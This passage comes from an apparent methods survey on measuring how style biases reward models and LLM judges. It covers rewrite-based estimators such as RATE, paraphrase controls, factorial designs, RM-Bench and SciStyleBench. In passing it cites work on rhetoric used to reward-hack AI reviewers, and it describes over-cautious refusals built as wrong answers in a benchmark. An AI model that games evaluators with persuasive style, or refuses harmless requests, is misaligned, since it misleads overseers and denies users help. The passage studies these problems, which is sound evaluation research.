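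Experimenters can measure their checker's error rate by having people label a random sample of rewrites and by planting known omissions and additions. Suppose 200 of 1,000 rewrites are faulty, and the checker catches 70% of them while wrongly rejecting 5% of the good ones. It accepts 60 faulty rewrites and 760 good ones, so about 7% of the accepted set is faulty. If most of those faulty rewrites have lost a qualification, they could produce a small but false style effect.

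### Checking length and fluency, and reading the texts

Finally, the experimenter should report the average length of each version and the typical ratio between them, and check whether one version is more grammatical or repetitive than the other. Absolute length can matter even when both versions have the same words. Ballı compared plain answers with the same answers with a bullet point in front. DeepSeek chose the bulleted version 43% of the time for very short Turkish answers and 81% of the time for answers with 16 or more words. Ballı always showed the versions in the same order, so position may account for part of these figures.

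Ballı's main result shows how badly an experiment can go wrong if nobody reads the texts. He asked DeepSeek to write wrong answers in Turkish and had three models choose between these and correct answers. One judge, GLM, chose correctly only about 64% of the time, compared with 96% on an English benchmark. The gap appeared with 50 items and persisted with 500. When Gemini wrote the wrong answers instead, GLM's accuracy rose to 100%, which suggested that DeepSeek's errors were especially hard for GLM to detect.

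A setting meant for one-letter verdicts had also cut off DeepSeek's answers after five tokens (word fragments). Of the supposed wrong answers, 81% were the start of a conversational opening such as "of course", 12% were copies of the correct answer, and the rest were other fragments. Ballı had noticed that they averaged about two words, compared with about 45 for Gemini's, but took this as a sign that very short texts are hardest for weak judges. Only reading the texts revealed the problem. With the setting fixed, GLM scored 100% on 80 items.

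He now recommends reading 15 to 20 texts from each condition before calculating anything. If a proportion *p* of the texts is faulty, the number needed for a probability *C* of seeing at least one is:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

To be 99% sure of finding at least one faulty text, a checker needs to read 13 texts if 30% are faulty, 44 if 10% are, and 90 if 5% are. Reading 20 texts will therefore expose a broken pipeline, but it can easily miss a rewriter that drops a qualification in one answer out of twenty.

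### The bias from discarding failed rewrites

Rewrites rarely fail at random, so discarding the failures can skew the sample. A rewriter can drop more from an answer with many conditions than from a one-line fact, so the answers that remain tend to be simpler. The invented figures below show how this can change the estimated effect.

| Type of answer | Number | Effect of formality on score | Rewrites that pass |
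|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 60 | +0.2 | 57 |
| Heavily qualified | 40 | +1.0 | 12 |

The average effect is 0.52 across all 100 answers but only 0.34 across the 69 that survived. Weighting the two groups by their original sizes, 60 and 40, would give the correct average if the surviving answers in each group resemble the discarded ones. That is a large assumption when only 12 of the 40 heavily qualified answers survived. Repairing failed rewrites by hand is slower but avoids the problem. Where that isn't practical, the experimenter should report how many rewrites failed and why, compare the discarded answers with the rest, and repeat the analysis with the failures included. If an answer has several variants and one fails, dropping the whole set ensures that all variants are compared on the same answers.

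Filtering pairs by the evaluator's own preferences is worse. Srivastava and colleagues keep a training pair only if an existing reward model's preference is more than 0.2 away from the correct label. For pairs that should tie, this removes every pair where the model gives either answer a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. This makes sense in training, since the model has little left to learn from those pairs, but it would badly distort the results of an experiment. If a reward model showed no preference in 80 of 100 pairs and strongly favoured the formal version in the other 20, the filter would keep only those 20, and the model would look completely biased towards formality.

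### One model as both rewriter and judge

If the same model rewrites the answers and judges them, it may prefer the rewrites because they resemble its own writing, and the experiment would count this as a preference for the style. The model may also miss the same errors in both roles. If it drops an important condition when rewriting, it may fail to detect the loss when checking or judging. Human workers can also end up checking their own work. In CEBaB, they accidentally labelled their own edits 642 times, although removing those labels affected the majority label in only 24 cases.

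Problems other than self-preference can arise when a model judges answers it wrote. DeepSeek wrote the faulty answers and was also one of Ballı's judges, and it chose correctly on its own items only 88% of the time. Ballı briefly considered whether judging its own text had affected its choices, but the deficit disappeared once he fixed the length limit.

Using models from different developers as rewriter, checker and judge reduces the risk, and repeating the experiment with a second rewriter shows how much the result depends on the first. Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemma-3-27B-IT, a smaller model with public weights. Their reward model's lead on reWordBench over a model trained only on the original data fell from 12.7 to 7.9 percentage points. The method still worked, but a good part of the gain depended on the choice of rewriter. Google developed both rewriters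 and the reward model's base model, so a rewriter from another developer would have been a stronger test.

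## Correcting for changes the rewriter was not asked to make

Rewrites that pass every check still tend to differ from their originals in small, unrequested ways. GPT-4o, for example, tends to correct typos. If a formal version scores half a point higher than the original, some of the gain may come from better spelling. Discarding the affected rewrites won't help when nearly all of them are affected, so the usual solution is to compare two rewritten texts.

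### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues do this with the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE), which has four steps:

1. Label each answer by whether it has the feature (*W* = 1) or lacks it (*W* = 0).
2. Have a language model rewrite the answer to the opposite value and change nothing else.
3. Have the same model rewrite the result back to the starting value.
4. Score both rewritten texts, and subtract the score of the one without the feature from the score of the one with it.

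The original's own score plays no part in the estimate. If Re(*y*, *w*) is the rewrite of answer *y* to value *w*, the estimated effect for an answer that starts with the feature is:

$$\delta = R\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x, \text{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

For an answer that starts without it, the estimate is:

$$\delta = R\big(x, \text{Re}(y,1)\big) - R\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)\big)$$

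The average δ among answers that originally had the feature is an estimate of the ATT, and the average among the others is an estimate of the ATU. The ATE is their weighted average, as before.

Reber and colleagues illustrate the method with a feature that should not matter to a reward model, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They put typos into 30% of the words, but only in reviews that start with a vowel. The scores for two of the reviews are:

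| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 | −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0 | −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1 |

GPT-4o cut "It was" from the start of the first review and also fixed the spelling. A second rewrite restored "It was" but not the typos. Comparing the original with only the first rewrite therefore makes an initial vowel seem to lower the reward model's score a lot, when the model was penalising the typos.

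The second review also has an off-target change. GPT-4o invented a breakup by changing "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" and then to "My ex-girlfriend". Both rewritten versions contain the breakup, so it can't explain the difference of −0.1 between them.

The extra rewrites are cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost Reber and colleagues about $60.

### Why the errors cancel

Suppose an answer's score is the sum of two parts. One part, *f*, depends on the target feature and on properties that rewriting never alters, such as the topic. The other part, *g*, depends on properties that rewriting may alter, such as spelling. Let *g*₀ be the value of the second part for the original, and *ḡ* its average value for rewritten texts. The expected estimates are then:

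| Method | Answer starts with the feature | Answer starts without it |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite | *f*(1) − *f*(0) + (*g*₀ − *ḡ*) | *f*(1) − *f*(0) + (*ḡ* − *g*₀) |
| Two rewrites | *f*(1) − *f*(0) | *f*(1) − *f*(0) |

With two rewrites, *ḡ* is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This cancellation is the core of the proof by Reber and colleagues that RATE is unbiased under its assumptions.

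The table also shows that the error from a single rewrite has opposite signs in the two groups. Suppose formality raises a text's score by 0.2 points and the rewriter's tidying raises it by 0.5. Single rewrites would then give an ATT of −0.3 and an ATU of 0.7. With equal groups, these average to the correct 0.2, but anyone who looked at the groups separately would conclude that the evaluator penalizes formality in formal answers and rewards it in casual ones. The average is also wrong if one group starts with more typos, because tidying then raises that group's scores more.

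### When the rewriter treats the two directions differently

RATE assumes that off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, the rewriter must be as likely to fix a typo when making a text formal as when making it casual, though it doesn't have to make the same change every time.

Length is a difficult case. Suppose a shop's reply says only that a customer can return a coat within 30 days, and the rewriter lengthens it by adding that the tags must still be on. If the rewriter deletes this condition when it shortens the reply, the long version has a fact that the short one lacks, and RATE counts the fact's value as an effect of length. If the rewriter keeps the condition, both versions contain the fact, so it doesn't affect the comparison, but the "short" version is longer than the original and the two texts differ less in length.

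One of the published examples shows something like the second outcome. An answer about solid-state drives lists "smaller form factors" (more compact sizes) as an advantage. After the answer is lengthened and then shortened, the list also includes an explanation that the drives suit compact devices. The original, lengthened and re-shortened versions score 0.134, 0.174 and 0.163, so the estimated effect of length falls from 0.040 with one rewrite to 0.010 with two. Some of that fall is a proper correction for better layout and added explanation, but the rest may occur because the re-shortened version is no longer very short.

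Rewriting errors can also build up. In RATE, one of the compared texts has been through the rewriter once and the other twice. A rewriter that loses 5% of the claims on every pass leaves 95% of them in the first text and about 90% in the second, even if it treats both directions alike. A third rewrite can test for this because it has the same style as the first. Their average scores should match, and a gap would mean the rewriter is still changing something other than style.

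The original answer also needs a clear value for the feature being changed. Reber and colleagues labelled a neutral question about folding clothes as negative in sentiment. When it was rewritten back to negative, it became a question about whether the clothes were "annoyingly the same size", so the comparison used an artificially irritable version of the question. They recommend using only datasets in which the feature is consistently well defined.

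### When the feature interacts with the off-target change

RATE also assumes that off-target changes affect the score by the same amount whether or not the answer has the feature. Suppose an evaluator gives casual answers 6 points regardless of typos, but gives formal answers 7 if they are clean and 5 if they have typos. Making a casual answer formal while keeping its typos would lower its score by 1. RATE would instead report a gain of 1, which is correct only for clean answers, because the rewriter removes the typos from both versions being compared.

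A script can check for such interactions by putting the same typos back into both rewritten texts. If the difference between their scores changes, the two influences interact. *Content vs. Form* (2026) applies a related check to student essays. It rewrites each essay to six levels of writing quality and tests whether moving between levels changes the score equally for students from richer and poorer backgrounds. The scores of both groups moved roughly in parallel, as expected if style adds to the score without interacting with content. This result covers only essay scoring, so other evaluators and features need their own check.

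### Tests with known answers

Reber and colleagues tested RATE in settings where they had a good idea of the correct result. In the vowel experiment, they gradually increased the share of misspelled words in reviews that start with a vowel. The effect of the vowel should stay at zero. The naive and single-rewrite estimates grew more negative, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

In the sentiment-classifier experiment described earlier, where length should have almost no effect, a single rewrite did much better than the naive method. Its estimate stayed near zero but drifted further below zero as the correlation between length and positive sentiment grew, while RATE's estimate didn't drift.

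A third test measured the effect of helpfulness on scores from the reward model ArmoRM, using answers in which helpfulness and complexity were increasingly correlated. The true effect was unknown but should have stayed constant. The naive estimate rose as the correlation increased, while both rewriting methods gave fairly steady estimates, with RATE the steadier.

These tests are good evidence that RATE resists misleading correlations in the data. They provide much less evidence about how it performs when the rewriter behaves differently in the two directions. GPT-4o corrects typos in both directions, so the vowel test nearly satisfies the assumption by design. Extra facts have little effect on a sentiment classifier's scores, so those scores wouldn't reveal that lengthening adds facts. In the helpfulness test, a constant error would be indistinguishable from a constant effect.

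### Length effects on real reward models

Besides inflating length effects, as mentioned earlier, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for complexity and helpfulness on real reward models, and smaller effects for sentiment. The choice of method can change how well a proposed fix appears to work. NCSOFT designed a reward model to correct several suspected biases in an earlier one, FsfairX, including a bias towards length. RATE suggests that the new model's improvement on length is smaller than it first appears, and that the model may have started to penalise complexity.

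Reber and colleagues also publish the scores of eight randomly chosen answers from a length experiment. The average length effect across these answers is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. The effect is positive for all eight answers with one rewrite, but for only five with two.

In the same scores, however, the four answers that started short gained 0.025 on average after being lengthened and then shortened, while the four that started long lost 0.009 after being shortened and then lengthened. If the rewriter had only tidied the text, both groups should have gained. The second rewrite may have only partly restored the original length or content, although with four answers per group, the pattern could easily be due to chance. If it holds more widely, RATE understates the effect of length. So it seems safe to conclude that naive estimates are too high, but the true effect may be larger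 than RATE's estimate.

### A paraphrase-only control

A simpler remedy is to have the rewriter reword the original without changing the style under test. The experimenter then compares the restyled version with this paraphrase instead of with the original. For an answer that starts without the feature, the estimate is:

$$\delta = R\big(x, \text{Re}(y,1)\big) - R\big(x, \text{Para}(y)\big)$$

The difference between the paraphrase and the original measures the effect of rewriting itself, which can be large. In *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026), Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to score 674 peer reviews and 4,044 rewrites of them on 29 measures of review quality. The rewrites were supposed to keep every judgment and recommendation, but scores still shifted significantly on 23 of the 29 measures.

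The direction of the shift depended on the measure. Comprehensiveness rose by 0.38 on a five-point scale, while a measure of analytical depth that compares each review with a human-written one fell by 1.19 on a ten-point scale. An experimenter therefore can't reuse another study's correction, and has to run the control with the same rewriter, judge and scoring prompt. Some of the shifts may also be justified, because the content may have changed in a few pairs. Human annotators checked 50 of the pairs, and 94% of their judgments were that both versions gave a paper's author essentially the same feedback.

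If the paraphrase and the original don't differ significantly, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. Amirshahi and colleagues therefore also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an average shift larger than a chosen limit. Only six measures passed. The limit was 0.2 standard deviations of the score differences, which can be very strict for a stable measure. One measure failed with an average shift of 0.012 on a five-point scale, which few people would worry about. A limit based on the smallest style effect of practical interest would be easier to defend.

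The same logic applies to tests of whether a judge notices real changes. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made small edits to scientific claims. Some edits changed how far a claim went beyond its evidence, and others changed only the wording. They argue that a judge's response to the first kind can't be interpreted without its response to the second, because a judge that changed its verdict after every edit would look perfectly sensitive. When decision thresholds were set so that the judges kept at least 90% of their verdicts after wording-only edits, the judges changed only about 32% of their verdicts when the claim itself changed.

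### What the control instruction should say

A paraphrase-only control works if the paraphrasing instruction causes the same off-target changes as the restyling instruction. "Rephrase the following text" is about as neutral as a prompt can be. It is one of the prompts that *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) used to study the effects of neutral rewriting. Others ask for better grammar, a more concise text or a more polished academic style. Those would make poor controls in an experiment on formality or length, because they change the attribute being tested.

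Even a neutral prompt may lead to lighter editing than an instruction to make every sentence formal. Giving the rewriter an irrelevant target can even out the amount of editing. *CHASE* (2026) studies documents that a model repeatedly rewrites to rank higher. In its control, the model also rewrites repeatedly but targets randomly chosen features. For news documents, the link between quality and ranking weakened by 0.104 in the main experiment and by 0.036 in the control, so about a third of the decline also occurred without any attempt to rank higher. For retail and debate documents, the link did not weaken in the control.

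### Rewriting in opposite directions

Another option is to rewrite the same original once in each direction and compare the two versions. Each version is rewritten only once, so errors can't build up as they can in RATE. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) uses this comparison to separate the direction of a change from the effect of rewriting alone. The method suits features like confidence, where most originals fall in the middle and a label of 0 or 1 would be arbitrary.

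Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance? Linguistic Bias in LLM-based Peer Review*, had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a tentative version of 504 conference papers. All six LLM reviewers favoured the confident versions. But the tentative versions were further from the originals in how much they hedged. The originals averaged 1.5 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 0.8 in the confident versions and 13.6 in the tentative ones. All six reviewers scored the tentative versions significantly below the originals, while only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. Most of the gap between the confident and tentative versions therefore seems to be a penalty for heavy hedging.

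The tentative versions also scored lower on an automatic measure of factual consistency with the original, 0.895 compared with 0.965 for the confident versions. Removing the hedges and emphatic words raised the tentative versions' score only to 0.935, so some of the content may have changed too. Vasu and colleagues dealt with this by adding hedges to individual sentences in the confident versions and leaving the surrounding text alone. All three reviewers they tested gave the hedged versions significantly lower scores, which is stronger evidence that the hedges themselves matter.

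### Choosing a correction

| Method | Texts compared | Rewrites per answer for one feature | Rewrites per answer for five features | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATE | First rewrite and rewrite back | 2 | 10 | Second rewrite doesn't fully reverse the first |
| Paraphrase-only control | Restyled version and paraphrase | 2 | 6 | Paraphrasing changes less than restyling |
| Opposite rewrites | One rewrite in each direction | 2 | 10 | One direction changes more than the other |

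For a single feature, RATE and the paraphrase-only control need the same number of rewrites. RATE is usually the better choice if the feature is either present or absent and easy to reverse, as with an opening compliment. The paraphrase-only control needs fewer rewrites for several features because they can share a paraphrase. It is also preferable when the rewriter can't reliably undo its own changes, which probably includes most work on length. Opposite rewrites are best for features that come in degrees. If the budget allows, running two of the methods on the same answers is a useful check, since they fail for different reasons.

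Correction may be unnecessary if the aim is to reduce a bias rather than measure it. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) used single rewrites and automatic preservation checks to find score changes that a panel of LLM judges tends to share, then gave those changes less weight when combining the judges' scores. If the judges also respond to the rewriter's habits, giving that response less weight is probably harmless or even helpful. The method still depends on the content staying the same, because otherwise it would also suppress the judges' response to quality. Shin and Sala show that their estimate is accurate only when the effect of unintended content changes is small compared with that of the surface changes.

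He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, object that methods like RATE need the experimenter to choose the features in advance and to make new rewrites for every new answer. They trained a model to propose explanations for a reward model's preferences, and tested each one by adding the proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Each test uses a single rewrite, so any general tidying by the rewriter would make the addition test too easy and the removal test too hard. For one of their explainers, 65% of proposals passed the addition test and 59% the removal test, which fits that concern, although removal may be harder to do well. 48% passed both. Requiring both is sensible, but it gives a yes-or-no answer rather than an estimate of the effect's size.

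### Styles that change together

None of these methods removes an off-target change that reverses whenever the target change is reversed. If making an answer concise always makes it seem less expert, and lengthening it again makes it seem more expert, the difference in apparent expertise remains part of the estimated effect of conciseness.

Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, found many such links between styles. They asked three language models to respond in one of 12 styles, such as "concise" or "friendly", and had an LLM judge compare each response with one written without a style instruction. Responses written to be concise won only 25.6% of the comparisons on expertise. The links were often asymmetric. Asking for expertise made responses seem more efficient (a 66.0% win rate), but asking for efficiency made them seem less expert (34.6%).

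The models wrote new answers instead of rewriting existing ones, so a rewriter told to keep every claim might not have the same side effects. The judge, Qwen3-8B, is also a small model that may treat length as a sign of expertise. The results are still a good guide to what to measure in the rewrites. In a test of conciseness, for example, raters could score both versions for apparent expertise as well as length.

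Telling the rewriter to hold the second style constant may not work. When Cho and colleagues asked Llama 3 to be both concise and expert, its win rate on expertise rose from 28% to 71%, but its win rate on conciseness fell from 81% to 48%. That 48% is about the same as with no style instruction. If the rewriter can't separate two styles, the experiment measures their joint effect, and the write-up should name both styles.

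## Crossing correctness with style in one design

A factorial design tests every combination of two or more properties. For the coat question, it needs four answers, with the right price and the wrong price each given in a plain and a polished version. Suppose an experimenter writes four such answers to each of many questions, and an evaluator accepts or rejects each answer. The acceptance rates below are invented.

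| | Plain | Polished | Effect of polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80% | 90% | +10 points |
| Wrong | 30% | 50% | +20 points |
| Effect of being right | +50 points | +40 points | |

### Main effects and interactions

The main effect of a property is its average effect across the levels of the other property. The main effect of correctness is 45 points, the average of 50 and 40, and the main effect of polish is 15 points, the average of 10 and 20. The interaction measures how much the effect of one property depends on the other. It is 10 points, because polish adds 10 points more to wrong answers than to right ones. Calculating it from the effect of correctness gives the same number, because correctness adds 10 points less to polished answers than to unpolished ones.

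A regression can describe the same table. If *C* is 1 for a right answer and *S* is 1 for a polished one, the acceptance rate in per cent is:

$$30 + 50C + 20S - 10CS$$

The coefficient of 20 in this output is the effect of polish on wrong answers only, because *C* is 0 for those. Coding each property as −½ and ½ instead makes the coefficients equal the main effects, 45 and 15.

An experiment that tests style and correctness separately can miss the largest style effect in the table. Ballı, for example, added bullet points only to correct answers and measured accuracy in a different comparison. With the evaluator in the table, that design would show that polish raises acceptance of right answers by 10 points and that correctness raises acceptance of plain answers by 50 points. It would not show that polish raises acceptance of wrong answers by 20 points, which is usually the more worrying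 problem.

With equal group sizes and similar noise, detecting an interaction between correctness and style takes four times as many answers as detecting a main effect of the same size. A main effect averages two differences, while an interaction subtracts one from the other, so the interaction's standard error is twice as large.

### How RM-Bench makes right and wrong answers

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) applied a crossed design to reward models in *RM-BENCH*. Each prompt in their benchmark has one right and one wrong answer, which they produced differently in each domain.

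| Domain | Prompts | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | GPT-4o's answer | The same answer after GPT-4o inserted a factual error |
| Maths | 529 | A GPT-4o attempt that reaches the known solution | Another attempt that doesn't |
| Code | 228 | A GPT-4o attempt that passes unit tests | Another attempt that fails them |
| Safety, harmless request | 157 | GPT-4o's helpful answer | A refusal by GPT-4o under an over-cautious instruction |
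| Safety, harmful request | 284 | GPT-4o's refusal | A harmful answer from an uncensored Llama model |

To create the chat errors, Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o with 23 worked examples of how to corrupt a sentence. Human annotators then checked both the correct and the corrupted answers. The answers in one pair differ only in whether they say Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, which is correct, or entanglement, which is wrong. A reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. When the wrong answer had an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, it scored 4.66.

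The safety pairs are much less subtle, because a refusal and a helpful answer have almost nothing in common. The top reward model of 2024 got 95.7% of them right, compared with 60.6% in maths and 54.5% in code, so the average over all domains overstates how well reward models spot errors.

### Three styles and nine pairings

GPT-4o's answers are usually detailed and formatted in Markdown, so Liu and colleagues treated the originals as the most polished style. They had GPT-4o remove the Markdown to make a detailed plain version, then summarise that version to make a concise one. Each prompt therefore has three right answers and three wrong ones, which form nine right-wrong pairs.

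| Right answer | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Accuracy at each difficulty is the average over its three pairings, and guessing would score 50%. In terms of the earlier coat example, if *c* is the credit for being correct and *s* is the credit for polish, the right answer leads by *c* + *s* in an easy pair, *c* in a normal pair, and *c* − *s* in a hard pair. A large gap between easy and hard accuracy therefore indicates that style strongly influences judgments, and hard accuracy below 50% suggests that style often outweighs correctness.

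### What the three styles leave out

RM-Bench covers three of the four combinations of length (short or long) and formatting (plain or Markdown). It has no short answers with Markdown, so it can't show whether bold type and bullets help a short answer, or whether length and formatting interact.

Even for long answers, the Markdown and plain versions differ in more than formatting. Correct answers to the safety prompts average 385 tokens with Markdown and 172 without, and removing the symbols alone is unlikely to account for that gap. In the published cat example, the Markdown version describes the sealed box, the radioactive atom and the poison, while the plain version omits all three. A reward model that prefers the Markdown version may therefore be responding to its fuller explanation.

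The concise versions probably lose even more content, because summarising shortens the correct chat answers from 351 tokens to 40. A summary could also drop the inserted error, leaving no wrong answer to detect. Liu and colleagues describe checks on the original answers but none on the rewrites.

The normal pairs are not perfectly matched either. The detailed wrong answers in the chat domain average 406 tokens, about 16% more than the right ones, so a preference for length slightly lowers normal accuracy too. Choosing a wrong answer is still an error, but these mismatches make the gap between easy and hard accuracy an unreliable measure of formatting bias in particular.

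### Scores since 2024

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading reward model when RM-Bench was published, scored 46.6% on the benchmark's hard pairs. This is RM-Bench's best-known result. The paper's abstract calls it average performance, but the model's overall average was 70.1%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) has since reported 93.5% on hard pairs for a successor of the same size, trained on 26 million curated preference pairs plus others whose labels had been reversed.

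Smaller training sets still produce strongly biased reward models. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) trained several small models on about 40,000 preference pairs, and none scored above 44% on hard pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) started from a similarly biased model and reduced its bias by reweighting the training pairs.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
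|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (tested in 2024) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M (2025) | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, standard design (2026) | 79.1% | 60.2% | 34.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini with AdaJudge (2026) | 92.2% | 66.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training (2026) | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
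| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training (2026) | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |

An overall average can hide changes in how much a model relies on style. AdaJudge, a new way of combining a model's internal signals into a score, raised Phi-3.5-mini's average from 58.0% to 59.8%. But hard accuracy fell by almost 14 points while easy accuracy rose by 13, so the model now relies much more on style. AdaJudge hardly changed Gemma's average, but hard accuracy rose by 14 points, easy accuracy fell by as much, and normal accuracy dropped by only 1.5 points. Gemma now relies less on style and picks the better answer about as well as before. SOLAR does better on hard pairs than on easy ones, which suggests that it favours plain answers.

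Wang and colleagues chose their training weights to lower easy accuracy and raise hard accuracy on RM-Bench, so RM-Bench is not an independent test of the improvement. On RewardBench 2, which they did not use to set the weights, accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.0%.

LLM judges also do well now. *Open Rubric System* (2026) has a judge list the differences between two answers, write weighted criteria, and compare the answers on each. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, it averages 93.0% across RM-Bench's three difficulties, so its hard accuracy must be at least 79% even if its easy and normal accuracy are both 100%. With the smaller Qwen3-8B as the judge, it still averages 92.4%, compared with 82.6% for a Skywork reward model built on Qwen3-8B. The best evaluators therefore no longer typically choose style over correctness on hard pairs, though cheaply trained ones often still do.

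### SciStyleBench

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, test LLM judges on research proposals instead of answers. Their benchmark, SciStyleBench, takes 600 ideas from machine-learning conference papers and has DeepSeek-V3 prepare 15 variants of each:

- Three reference versions: the original, a paraphrase and a plain version without rhetoric.
- Five changes of style: wordier, more visionary, more confident, more insistent on novelty, or more focused on applications.
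- Three changes of substance: a hollow version without its supporting content, a flawed one with faulty logic, and an enriched one with added content.
- Four mixtures, such as a flawed idea in confident language.

These variants include two complete two-by-two designs. The plain, confident, flawed and confidently flawed versions cross confidence with sound logic, and the plain, wordy, enriched and wordy enriched versions cross wordiness with added content. A third design is incomplete because one hollow version is both visionary and insistent on novelty, but no sound version combines those two styles.

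A judge scores each of 9,000 variants for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity in three settings. It sees no literature in the first, a fixed set of papers from the idea's field in the second, and 50 papers retrieved for that idea in the third. It sees only the papers' titles and abstracts, and within a setting, every variant of an idea comes with the same papers.

Ji and colleagues summarise the results with three metrics:

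- The Substance Recognition Rate is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the version with better substance higher, for example plain above flawed.
- The Adversarial Win Rate is the share in which a strong, plainly written idea beats a weak one in persuasive language.
- The Style Bias Index measures how much style changes the score when the substance stays the same.

### What the Style Bias Index measures

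If *J* is the judge's score for a version, the index for a given style is an average over ideas and scoring dimensions:

$$\text{SBI} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|(J_{\text{styled}} - J_{\text{plain}}) - (J_{\text{para}} - J_{\text{plain}})\big| = \mathbb{E}\,\big|J_{\text{styled}} - J_{\text{para}}\big|$$

The plain version's score cancels out, so the index is the average absolute difference between the scores of the styled and paraphrased versions. Comparing with a paraphrase controls for the effect of rewriting, but taking absolute values causes two problems.

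One is that the index can't show whether a style raises or lowers scores. The other is that random noise makes it positive even if style has no effect. If each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the expected index for an unbiased judge is:

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\,\sigma$$

An error of half a point would therefore produce an index of about 0.56, close to the study's average of 0.566 for direct judging. Some of that is surely real bias, but the index alone can't show how much. Scoring a second paraphrase of each idea would give a baseline for noise, and the average signed difference would show the direction of the effect.

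Including clarity also inflates the overall index. Style affects clarity scores more than any other dimension's, with an index of 1.185, but a clarity score should depend on how someone writes. Excluding clarity would lower the overall index from 0.566 to roughly 0.41.

### Results on SciStyleBench

| Judge | Setting | Style Bias Index | Substance Recognition Rate | Adversarial Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
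| Average of four general-purpose judges | All three | 0.566 | 0.504 | 0.554 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | No literature | 0.780 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No literature | 1.354 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | No literature | 0.487 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Retrieved papers | 0.202 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| OpenReviewer | Fixed set of papers | 0.078 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last row shows why the Style Bias Index isn't enough on its own. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, looks almost free of stylistic bias when given a fixed set of papers, but it never scores the better idea higher. Ji and colleagues attribute this to score collapse, meaning that the judge gives nearly everything the same score. The other two metrics count ties as failures, so an indifferent judge that always ties would score 0 on both, not 0.5.

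DeepSeek-V3.2 shows a milder version of the same problem. When it is given retrieved papers, its style index falls by more than half, but it also detects differences in substance far less often. Qwen3.5-4B is much better at picking the stronger idea, even though its style index is higher than DeepSeek's.

Ji and colleagues also trained a small model, SciStyleExtractor, to give the judge a description of a proposal's style and guidance on how to avoid rewarding it. The four general-purpose judges' average scores changed to 0.501, 0.759 and 0.899. The judges improved mostly at recognising substance, and the style index fell so little that a change in noise might account for it. Simply prompting the judges to consider the influence of style hardly helped (0.581, 0.551 and 0.571).

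The study understates its uncertainty. The published "standard errors" for the two rates equal *p*(1 − *p*)/100, which is a variance. The standard error is its square root, so for a rate of 0.86 it should be about 0.035 instead of 0.0012. The formula also implies that each rate comes from only 100 cases. Differences of a few points between judges are therefore unreliable, though large contrasts such as 0.86 against 0.02 still hold.

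### Leniency and lost discrimination

In the invented example, polish narrows the gap in acceptance rates between right and wrong answers from 50 points to 40, and the evaluator's accuracy on an equal mix of the two falls from 75% to 70%. Signal-detection analysis can show whether polish makes the evaluator worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or only more lenient.

The analysis assumes that each answer gives the evaluator some impression of correctness, and that the evaluator accepts it if the impression exceeds a threshold. Impressions of right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the centres of the curves, *d*′, measures how well the evaluator can discriminate. If *H* is the acceptance rate for right answers, *F* the rate for wrong ones, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, then:

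$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad t = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

Here *t* is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two curves. A negative *t* means the evaluator leans towards accepting. For plain answers, *z*(0.80) is 0.84 and *z*(0.30) is −0.52, so *d*′ is 1.37. The table adds a second evaluator that does lose its ability to discriminate.

| Answers | Accepted if right | Accepted if wrong | *d*′ | Threshold *t* |
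|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Polished, first evaluator | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Polished, second evaluator | 70% | 50% | 0.52 | −0.26 |

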